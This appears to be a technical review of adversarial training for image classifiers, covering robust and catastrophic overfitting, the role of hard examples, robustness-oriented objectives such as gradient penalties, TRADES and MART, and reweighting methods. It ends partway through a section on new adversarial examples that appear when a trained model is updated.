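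Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used the standard loop. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Run PGD for ten steps of 2/255 each.
3. Average the loss over the attacked images.
4. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower that average, holding the perturbations fixed.
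5. Move to the next batch and attack from scratch, since the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer work.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped just after the first cut, peaked at 56.8%, and then slid to 48.6% by the end. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, under both norms:

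| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | Final | L2 budget | Best robust accuracy | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

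The ImageNet figures come from further training robust models that another group had released. The final L-infinity figure for ImageNet is an average over five epochs whose results varied a lot, so its exact size means little.

The loss of robustness does not show up in clean accuracy. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 run with a ResNet-18 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Between the best checkpoint and the last, accuracy on clean test images rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% to 41.8%.

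The easiest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. It also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a real advance over plain adversarial training but which depended on picking an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network design against the same attack. Early stopping matched nearly all the gains that newer methods had reported up to then.

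Those comparisons used the test images to choose the checkpoint, which makes the result look better than it should, but the effect is small. On a smaller network, a checkpoint chosen with 1,000 images held out of training had 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

Other standard methods for reducing overfitting did worse than stopping early. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with the best setting of weight decay and 51.2% with cutout, which masks a patch of each training image. Wider networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, but it still fell as training continued. The only method that clearly beat early stopping combined it with 500,000 extra images.

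### What millions of generated images change

Robust overfitting is still a problem for anyone who trains on a small dataset. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it again on CIFAR-10, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists it alongside the persistent gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing. The strongest image classifiers now largely avoid it by training on generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective approach so far.

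The best evidence on how it works comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). They generated extra images with a diffusion model (a model that turns random noise into images) trained only on CIFAR-10. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, 35,000 of them generated, and every run lasted 400 epochs. Each generated image therefore appeared less often when the pool of generated images was larger, as shown in the second column.

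| Generated images | Appearances of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy at best epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |

With 20 million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack did not decline even over 2,400 epochs. It was 67.3% at both the best epoch and the last, and longer runs did better than shorter ones.

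These runs don't show whether every average over a finite training set goes wrong if training continues long enough. In the 2,400-epoch run, four in five images were generated, and each generated image appeared about five times. Showing each of them 400 times, as often as each image appears in the run with no generated data, would take about 200,000 epochs, which is far longer than training lasts in practice.

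In the same run, the network trained on each original CIFAR-10 image 480 times, more than in the run that lost nine points, but it lost no points. Repeating the original images therefore does not cause the loss by itself, and it is harmless when they make up a small enough part of the training data.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) measured robustness with proofs instead of attacks. Generated images closed most of the gap between training and test accuracy there too, so weak attacks can't explain the benefit either.

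By 2026, Huang and colleagues had reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. They used 50 million generated images and an extra training term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model. They reached 56.4% on ImageNet with perturbations half as large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had already reported 73.7% on CIFAR-10, but under its scaling laws, accuracy levels off below 100% regardless of how much data and computation are added. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that its best network got wrong. The attack has arguably changed the correct answer for those images, so they shouldn't count as adversarial examples.

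### Catastrophic overfitting

A separate failure with a confusingly similar name can occur when engineers train with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Some use FGSM because adversarial training with ten PGD steps per batch takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

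In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumped, while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. Networks that fail like this typically end up with almost no robustness to PGD and rarely recover on their own.

The network has learned to defeat the attack without becoming robust. Suppose that the correct class leads by 2 at the clean image, trails by 1 halfway along the attack's path, and leads by 3 at the end. FGSM tries only the end, so it misses the adversarial example in the middle. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this pattern in cross-sections of the decision boundary. After the collapse, a new boundary had appeared along the attack direction, and small FGSM steps fooled the network more often than full-sized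 ones. Further training also does little to correct this, because the network now trains only on points that it already classifies correctly.

In robust overfitting, a network resists a strong attack on its training images but not on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it resists a weak attack on both training and new images but fails against a strong attack on either. More data is the obvious thing to try against robust overfitting, while catastrophic overfitting calls for a better attack during training. A PGD test on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch would catch catastrophic overfitting.

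Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse to larger budgets. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also stopped clipping the perturbation afterwards, so it could exceed the nominal budget during training. This raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.6% to 47.6% and kept training stable up to 11/255. They don't claim to know why the collapse starts.

### Which training examples do the damage

Several explanations of robust overfitting blame memorisation, but they differ about what the network memorises.

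Dong and colleagues blame the labels. A standard label puts all the probability on one class, and adversarial training teaches the network to be that confident about every image within the budget. If a cat already looks rather like a dog, full confidence in "cat" may be the wrong target for altered versions of the photograph, even though "cat" is the right label for the original. The label is then effectively noisy without being a mistake, unlike the wrong labels that cause trouble in ordinary training.

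They offer two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting disappeared at small attack budgets, where full confidence is a more reasonable target. (The 2025 study of cross-class features likewise found it milder at 2/255 than at larger budgets.) And two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which training images were hardest under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty comes from the images rather than from a particular training run. Networks also have the capacity to memorise such images. When Dong and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones, a network trained with TRADES still fitted almost every attacked training image, although plain adversarial training failed to converge.

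A remedy based on this idea discourages predictions that are far from the running average of the network's earlier ones. It raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%, within a point of its peak. But several unrelated remedies also shrink the decline, so the success of one remedy is weak evidence for a particular cause.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the suspected causes more directly by changing the training set. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on test images, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images didn't change.

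Four further experiments bear on the cause:

- **Removing images.** Without the 10,000 hardest images, robust test accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%. Without the 10,000 easiest, it fell to 49.7%.
- **Holding images out.** A network that trained on the 5,000 hardest images resisted attacks on up to 100% of them. One that trained on everything else resisted attacks on none of them.
- **Training on hard images alone.** Ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest gave 77.6% clean test accuracy, almost as good as the 78.5% from the easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest gave 8.7% robust accuracy, worse than guessing among ten classes, against 39.6% from the easiest.
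- **Scrambling labels.** Random labels on the 5,000 hardest images barely changed robust test accuracy. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest lowered it throughout training.

Training on the hard images evidently helps a network classify clean images but adds almost nothing to its robustness. The scrambling result is the strongest evidence, because it means the correct labels on those images contributed almost nothing to robustness.

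An attack also increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. In a two-class linear classifier where the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by the image's distance to the boundary, an attack of length 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.27 to 0.38 for an image at distance 1, but only from 0.018 to 0.029 for an image at distance 4. An image's influence on the weights scales with this probability, so adversarial training gives still more influence to images near the boundary. This fits the dependence on attack budget that Lee and colleagues observed. Removing the hardest tenth of the images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 8/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255.

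Their formal theory adds less, because the harm follows almost immediately from its assumption that hard examples contain no feature that survives an attack, only fragile features and one that helps the network memorise them. The gain from removing hard images also doesn't show how much of the late decline they cause, because the 51.8% starting figure probably comes from a good checkpoint rather than the end of an overfitted run. That figure is close to the peaks other groups report for similar networks.

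A third proposed explanation is general overconfidence. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) compared the best and last checkpoints of a run and found that the last made much more certain predictions on attacked training images. They measured certainty by the variance of the logits. Scaling up the logits also raises this variance, so high certainty could easily be a symptom rather than a cause.

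Lee and colleagues' results help to separate general overconfidence from trouble with particular images. They softened the training labels in two ways, by the same average amount. Softening all labels evenly left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 52.0% under a strong attack, while concentrating the softening on hard images raised it to 54.0%. On SVHN, even softening also helped, but less than concentrated softening. If general overconfidence were the main cause, even softening should have worked about as well.

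Hard images are therefore the best-supported explanation of the three. They are also compatible with the account of Dong and colleagues, since full confidence is a poor target for a borderline image. It is less clear whether hard images also explain the success of generated data. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, so adding them would dilute the hard cases. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training accuracy fell as the pool grew, and they credit the benefit to generated images that are hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall if the network had too many images to memorise.

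### Step size and sharpness

Robust overfitting usually starts just after the learning rate drops, so the size of the training steps may be another cause. Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023), in *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, modelled adversarial training as a random process and concluded that robustness on new data improves with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This is consistent with when the overfitting starts, because a drop in the learning rate lowers that ratio.

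Two results count against this as a general explanation. Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden drop in learning rate with several gradual schedules, and robust accuracy still declined, though more smoothly and from a lower peak. Wang and colleagues, training with 5 million generated images, raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at the same initial learning rate. This cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size sixteenfold, yet AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.9% to 65.5%. The learning rate may well determine when a network starts to memorise without being the reason memorising does harm.

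A related idea involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable where sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and in ordinary training sharpness tends to rise to about that limit and stay there. Cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200. A network could then settle into narrow solutions where larger steps would have been unstable, and these solutions might fit individual training images too closely.

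*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* makes the sharpness explanation less likely. Sharpness fell far below $2/\eta$ during adversarial training, so raising that limit may have no effect. When small random perturbations replaced the attacks, the ordinary pattern returned, so the fall comes from the worst-case choice of perturbation and not merely from inputs that keep changing. However, the sharpness runs used a constant step size, squared error and the whole training set at every step, and the paper did not report how held-out robust accuracy changed alongside sharpness. The results therefore can't exclude the explanation for ordinary runs, where the learning rate drops partway through.

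The same study proves that adversarial training can fail in another way, using the example of a linear classifier with a single training input. The input has one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than the attacker's budget. Any weight on the small coordinates raises the attacked loss. Gradient descent keeps pushing those weights towards zero and overshooting, and the many small errors together outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. For any number of steps chosen in advance, some dataset of this kind keeps the attacked loss above a fixed level at every constant step size. This failure to lower the training objective can't be what happened to Rice and colleagues' networks, because their attacked training loss fell until the end of training.

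## Training objectives that aim at robustness

Many researchers have tried changing what training minimises, rather than stopping training early or freezing or resetting the network's early layers. When networks are tested with reliable attacks, objectives that limit how strongly a network responds to changes in its input close much of the gap between ordinary and robust networks, and far more of it than objectives that only give more weight to the worst training examples.

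### Penalising the input gradient

Suppose that training averages the loss on each clean input with the loss on an attacked copy. By the straight-line estimate of an attack's damage, this gives

$$\tfrac12\big[\text{loss}(x)+\text{loss}(x+\delta)\big] \;\approx\; \text{loss}(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x)\|_* .$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that, for small budgets, penalising the input gradient is therefore almost the same as training on this mixture. For L2 attacks, the penalty is the same as double backpropagation, a 1991 method for improving accuracy on new data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient penalties and training on attacked inputs gave nearly identical trade-offs between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The comparison used only small attacks, where the straight-line estimate is most accurate.

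The penalty depends on the slope of the loss rather than the position of the decision boundary, so it can shrink even if the boundary doesn't move. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits can reduce both the penalty and the loss.

A small gradient is also poor evidence of robustness in an ordinary network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The network withstood ten-step PGD on 0.25% of them, where the gradient norm averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack fooled the network on that 0.25% too, so PGD had probably failed there because the gradients were too small to follow.

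Even so, the penalty can work well when it is strong enough. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on clean ImageNet photographs with the objective

$$0.8\,\text{loss}(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x)\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = 4/255,$$

where $\sigma = 0.225$ adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. They compared it with adversarial training that used three PGD steps, starting both runs from a network with ordinary training.

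| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long. The close results at smaller budgets may slightly overstate how well the penalty compares, since the adversarially trained network had trained against attacks of 4/255.

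Earlier groups had found gradient penalties much weaker, possibly because of the type of neuron. Trained with the penalty, a ResNet-50 with its usual ReLU neurons reached 16.9% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy. The same design with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, reached 60.3% and 30.0%, close to the 59.3% and 32.6% it reached with adversarial training. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, which makes the slope hard to lower by gradient descent. The collapse in clean accuracy supports this explanation, because it suggests that the optimizer failed on the whole objective rather than just lowering the penalty without making the network robust.

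Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network with an objective that ignored the gradient's size and only aligned the slopes of the class scores with the edges in each photograph. The network's robust accuracy was 35.0%, well below the other two methods but far above zero.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, propose a penalty that depends on where the data lie. If $f$ is a single output of the network and $p$ is the density of the data, the penalty is

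$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x) + \nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the output's curvatures along each coordinate. The vector $\nabla \log p$ points towards denser data. When the data lie near a curved surface, it is mostly perpendicular to that surface, so the penalty targets directions in which the data barely vary. Melamed and colleagues identified those directions as a source of weakness. But the guarantee that Kozyra and Reinert prove limits the change in the average output when the whole input distribution shifts. It doesn't limit the worst change to a single image.

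### Moving the boundary away from the data

Since the average distance to the boundary fell in most of their networks, Wu and Yu added it to the objective:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \text{loss}(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{correct}} \min\big(\tau,\,d(x_i)\big).$$

Here $d(x_i)$ is the L2 distance to the boundary, and the cap $\tau$ prevents a few distant examples from dominating the average.

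The cap also determines which budget the objective targets. In the earlier example with ten training points, the classifier after one step has a margin of about 5.09 on nine points and misclassifies the tenth. The final classifier has a margin of 2.53 on all ten. With a cap of 2, the first classifier averages 1.8 and the final one averages 2.0, so the objective favours the final classifier, which withstands a budget of 2 on every point. With a cap of 3, the averages are 2.7 and 2.53, so the objective favours the first. This matches their robust accuracies at a budget of 3, which are 90% and 0%.

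The distance is too hard to compute for deep networks, so Wu and Yu replace it with the margin in the last layer's features. They also add a penalty, $\|WW^\top - I\|^2$ for each weight matrix $W$, to stop the layers from stretching small input changes into large feature changes. On CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised a fully connected network's accuracy from 10.0% to 35.7% under 1,000 steps of PGD at an L2 budget of 0.4. The penalty alone gave 32.6%, so the margin term added only about three points.

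A convolutional network reached 50.0% at the same budget, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training and 28.9% for ordinary training. At a budget of 0.2, adversarial training did better, with 61.8% compared with 57.9%. The full objective took about as long as ordinary training, so it would be attractive if the figures were similar under AutoAttack.

The MNIST figures give reason to doubt the robustness measured with the full objective. The convolutional network's accuracy under PGD was 97.9% at a budget of 0.5 and still 97.3% at 2.0. With only the stretching penalty, it fell from 97.2% to 27.0% over the same range. The very small drop with the full objective suggests that PGD stalled, as it probably did on the same network after ordinary training. The margin term rewards larger gaps between logits, which could flatten the cross-entropy loss whose gradient PGD follows.

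Nar and colleagues proposed differential training, which compares examples from opposite classes instead of fitting each label separately. For a linear classifier, the objective is

$$\sum_{i \in +}\;\sum_{j \in -}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w^\top(x_i-x_j)}\big).$$

Any value that both classes share cancels in the difference. The positive point $(11,1)$ and the negative point $(9,1)$ from the earlier example differ by $(2,0)$, so the second coordinate's weight stays at zero if training starts from zero weights. Setting the bias so that the decision boundary lies halfway between the two points gives a margin of 1 instead of 0.196.

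In a deep network, that objective didn't produce a large margin between images, so Nar and colleagues switched to a squared version. It asks the network's output $N$ to differ by exactly 1 between classes:

$$\sum_{i \in +}\;\sum_{j \in -}\big(N(x_i)-N(x_j)-1\big)^2 .$$

A four-layer convolutional network trained with an objective aimed at robustness to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 reached 94.65% clean test accuracy, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both fooled it far less often than the cross-entropy network. Its accuracy under PGD was nearly the same on training and test images, whereas adversarial training usually leaves a gap between the two.

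This would be an impressive result, but the tests predate AutoAttack and cover one small network on two classes. The result is somewhat credible because the squared objective doesn't reward a difference greater than 1, so masking by very large logits is unlikely. However, Walker and colleagues also used squared error, though on individual examples, and their network became less robust to AutoAttack as training continued. A convincing retest would include Square Attack and an attack on the gap between the two class scores, since AutoAttack's logit ratio needs at least three classes. It should also cover more than two classes, which would increase the number of pairs. CIFAR-10 has 25 million pairs of planes and horses alone, although training on a few per cent of them was enough to match the accuracy of cross-entropy.

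### Balancing accuracy against stability

An attacked network can fail on an input in two ways. It may already get the input wrong, or it may get it right but with the decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Robust error is the sum of these two shares. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based TRADES on this split, with one term for each:

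$$\text{loss}(x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

In TRADES, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities under attack are from those on the clean image. *SORA* (2026) gives the usual weight on this term for CIFAR-10 as $\beta = 6$, with ten PGD steps. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

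The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, so it penalises a change in confidence even when the answer stays right. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while another network gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Adversarial training assigns both networks the same loss, 0.51. TRADES assigns the first a loss of 1.46 and the second 0.49, although both withstand the attack. This helps explain why networks trained with TRADES tend to be less confident on clean images.

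The divergence sums over all classes, so when there are many, it can be dominated by ones that hardly matter. *THAT* (2021) argues that the many classes with probabilities close to zero account for most of the total.

MART puts more weight on examples that the network finds hard. If $x'$ is the attacked image, its objective is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

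The factor $1-p_y(x)$ multiplies the stability term by 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean input, and by 0.8 when that probability is 0.2.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, compared these methods with their own, called RAAT, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each figure is the average of three runs at the checkpoint that did best against PGD, with an L-infinity threat model:

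| Training | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 52.1% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| RAAT with a loss like MART's | 79.7% | 54.9% | 47.5% |

MART is more robust than plain adversarial training under PGD but not under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is five points lower. The same happens on a larger network, where MART's lead is 2.7 points under PGD and zero under AutoAttack. TRADES has a small but real robustness advantage over plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower.

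RAAT uses weaker perturbations on training images close to the decision boundary. This barely affected robustness, whereas weakening the perturbations on other images damaged it. The result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that hard images contribute almost nothing to robustness. RAAT also adds a loss term computed from two altered copies of each image. The term trains the network to make its prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

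The best version of RAAT builds on an existing method that averages the weights during training. It reached 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on a similar network, PreActResNet-18. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging had already reached 49.9% on that network, with slightly higher clean accuracy. These gains are small compared with the gain from more data. In the diffusion-model experiments, adding a million generated images raised peak AutoAttack accuracy by nine points.

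Other recent work puts similar terms to different uses. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) adds the divergence to cross-entropy when it generates the attacks, so that they disrupt all the network's probabilities as well as the correct one. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, try to get more from cheap one-step attacks. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits $z$ under a perturbation $\delta$. Cross-entropy never curves by more than 1/2 with respect to the logits, so

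$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \text{loss}(x) + \Delta^\top\nabla_z\,\text{loss}(x) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

You and Lee minimise the right-hand side and report better robustness with little extra training time. The last term penalises large changes in the logits even when they barely affect the loss. But in training, the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so a low value doesn't rule out a harmful perturbation that a one-step attack missed.

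### Giving more weight to the worst examples

Another group of objectives leaves the inputs alone and changes how training combines the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on its examples. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst share $\alpha$ of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest average loss of any group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Tilted loss gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\ell_i}$ in the gradient:

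$$\text{tilted loss} = \frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta\ell_i}\Big).$$

A small $\beta$ gives almost the mean, and a very large one gives almost the maximum.

In a large network, these objectives can all reach nearly zero together. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if $\bar\ell$ is the mean training loss, then

$$\bar\ell \;\le\; \text{CVaR} \;\le\; \frac{\bar\ell}{\alpha}, \qquad \max_i \ell_i \;\le\; n\,\bar\ell,$$

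and the tilted loss and the worst group's loss both lie between the mean and the maximum. With 50,000 examples and a mean of $10^{-8}$, no example can have a loss above 0.0005. Every training image then has a probability of at least 99.95% on its correct class. At that point none of these objectives can tell a network with a well-placed boundary from one with a poor boundary.

Fixed weights on examples also lose their effect in a linear classifier that keeps training. Multiplying an exponential loss $e^{-m}$ by a weight $c$ gives $e^{-(m-\log c)}$, which is the same as subtracting $\log c$ from the example's score $m$. As the scores grow without limit, this constant becomes negligible, and the classifier's parameters approach the same direction that Soudry and colleagues found for the unweighted average loss. This depends on the exponential tail of cross-entropy. If the loss fell like $1/m^2$,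 a weight of 4 would be equivalent to halving the score, and the effect would never fade.

In the linear example with 101 coordinates, an extreme case, all training examples have the same loss at every step, so the mean, the tail average, the tilted loss and the maximum are always equal. Training on any of them would produce the same run, including the same drop in L-infinity robustness.

Sagawa and colleagues encountered vanishing losses when they used group DRO. Their bird classifier already fitted the training images in its worst group perfectly, so its failures on new images came from poor generalisation. To keep the training losses from vanishing, they combined group DRO with either an unusually strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. Worst-group accuracy on unperturbed inputs rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and a language task.

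The two objectives also remain different when training examples are unlimited. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) wrote programs that generate a labelled scene from 13 to 69 numbers controlling its layout, lighting, shapes and poses. They trained networks to estimate the angles of a surface, pick out chairs or locate human joints, using a new scene for every training example. The worst case here is the hardest scene the program can produce, rather than the worst perturbation of a given image.

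They compared uniform sampling, CVaR on the worst 5% of each batch, tilted loss, and a method called Simple-PAT that searches for difficult scenes during training. Simple-PAT takes 224 of the 256 scenes in each batch from 16 parallel searches, which concentrate on settings where the current network does badly. To test each finished network, they used six search algorithms with a million tries each and added the hardest scenes found for other networks. The table leaves out the simpler of the two chair tasks:

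| Training | Surface angle, worst error | Chairs, worst loss | Joints, worst error | Joints, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 43.4° | 2.50 | 742 mm | 16 mm |
| CVaR | 38.4° | 2.49 | 691 mm | 40 mm |
| Tilted loss | 37.4° | 2.23 | 740 mm | 38 mm |
| Simple-PAT | 27° | 0.87 | 389 mm | 27 mm |

Reweighting achieved little even though the losses were very unequal. With uniform sampling, the median loss on the chair task in the table was 0.00002, about a hundred thousand times smaller than the worst loss. A more likely reason is that random batches rarely contain the hardest scenes. Each run drew 5.12 million scenes, so a type of scene with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn would appear about five times. By contrast, Simple-PAT sampled its most-visited 1% of settings 40 times as often as uniform sampling would.

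Adversarial training uses the same principle within a perturbation budget. It works because it searches for inputs missing from the dataset, which reweighting the existing examples cannot do. Simple-PAT's search can also miss such inputs, and on surface angles, two of 15 repeat runs still had a worst error above 40°.

### What robustness costs

Robust networks usually lose some clean accuracy, but it is less clear that they have to. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs between 0 and 1 whose labels alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. However, the attack changes the correct label, and the perfect classifier labels the changed input correctly too, so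 that input doesn't meet the definition of an adversarial example.

The 101-coordinate example is a better case if the strong first coordinate is right only 95% of the time and the hundred faint ones are always right. A classifier that uses the faint coordinates has 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can reverse them all and reduce its robust accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* makes essentially this argument. If the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged, no classifier can have both 100% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data.

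Standard image datasets probably don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness, because images with different labels usually differ by several times the attack budget. The loss of accuracy on these datasets more likely comes from limited data and imperfect training. On ImageNet, both the gradient penalty and adversarial training lowered the Swin Transformer's clean accuracy by more than six points. Increasing the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that mild training against PGD barely reduced accuracy, but that accuracy fell quickly once the training passed a certain strength.

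Most of the extra computation comes from running the network more times per batch. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass. The gradient penalty takes the equivalent of five passes, and adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight.

Protection may also fail against changes that the objective didn't cover. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, so training against the L-infinity budget doesn't cover every change the L2 budget allows. At very small budgets, the choice of norm may not matter much for images, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a gradient penalty for either norm protected against both. Protection can also fail when the budget is larger than in training. One of Durgule's networks lost most of its robustness at twice the budget it had trained on.

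On the simpler chair task, Simple-PAT's worst error rose steeply when the attacker used either of two search algorithms not used in training. Nugent and Deng describe the defence as "broken" by these attacks, although its worst error was still lower than that of the other methods.

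## New adversarial examples when a finished model is trained again

Engineers often train a finished network again, on new data or for a new task. The updated network may make fewer mistakes overall but have weak points that the old one lacked. Alex Ray, who doubts that adversarial training is a good route to safe advanced AI, conjectured in a forum comment that training in general removes ordinary errors and adds adversarial ones.

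Ray argued that a trained network has adversarial examples that didn't exist when training began, so training must have created them. Adversarial training removes some of them but probably adds others of a different kind, because a network that resists one type of attack often fails against another. Ray called this a wild conjecture and was unsure whether adversarial training would add or remove more examples in the long run. If it removes more, which Ray thought possible, a strong enough attacker and varied enough training inputs could eventually make a network as robust as anyone likes.

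Comparing a trained network with its untrained version gives weak evidence that training creates new adversarial examples. An untrained network with ten classes gets about one input in ten right by chance, so it already misclassifies roughly nine in ten of the inputs that will later fool the trained network. Training has mostly corrected the answers on nearby inputs and left the answers on these inputs wrong. Comparing two working versions of a network is a better test.

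### Counting in both directions

Call an adversarial example new if it fools the later model but not the earlier one. Robust accuracy can't reveal how many of these an update creates, because it records only the balance of gains and losses. Suppose that engineers test two versions of a classifier on the same 10,000 images:

| | Version two robust | Version two vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
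| **Version one robust** | 4,700 | 300 | 5,000 |
| **Version one vulnerable** | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | 5,200 | 4,800 | 10,000 |

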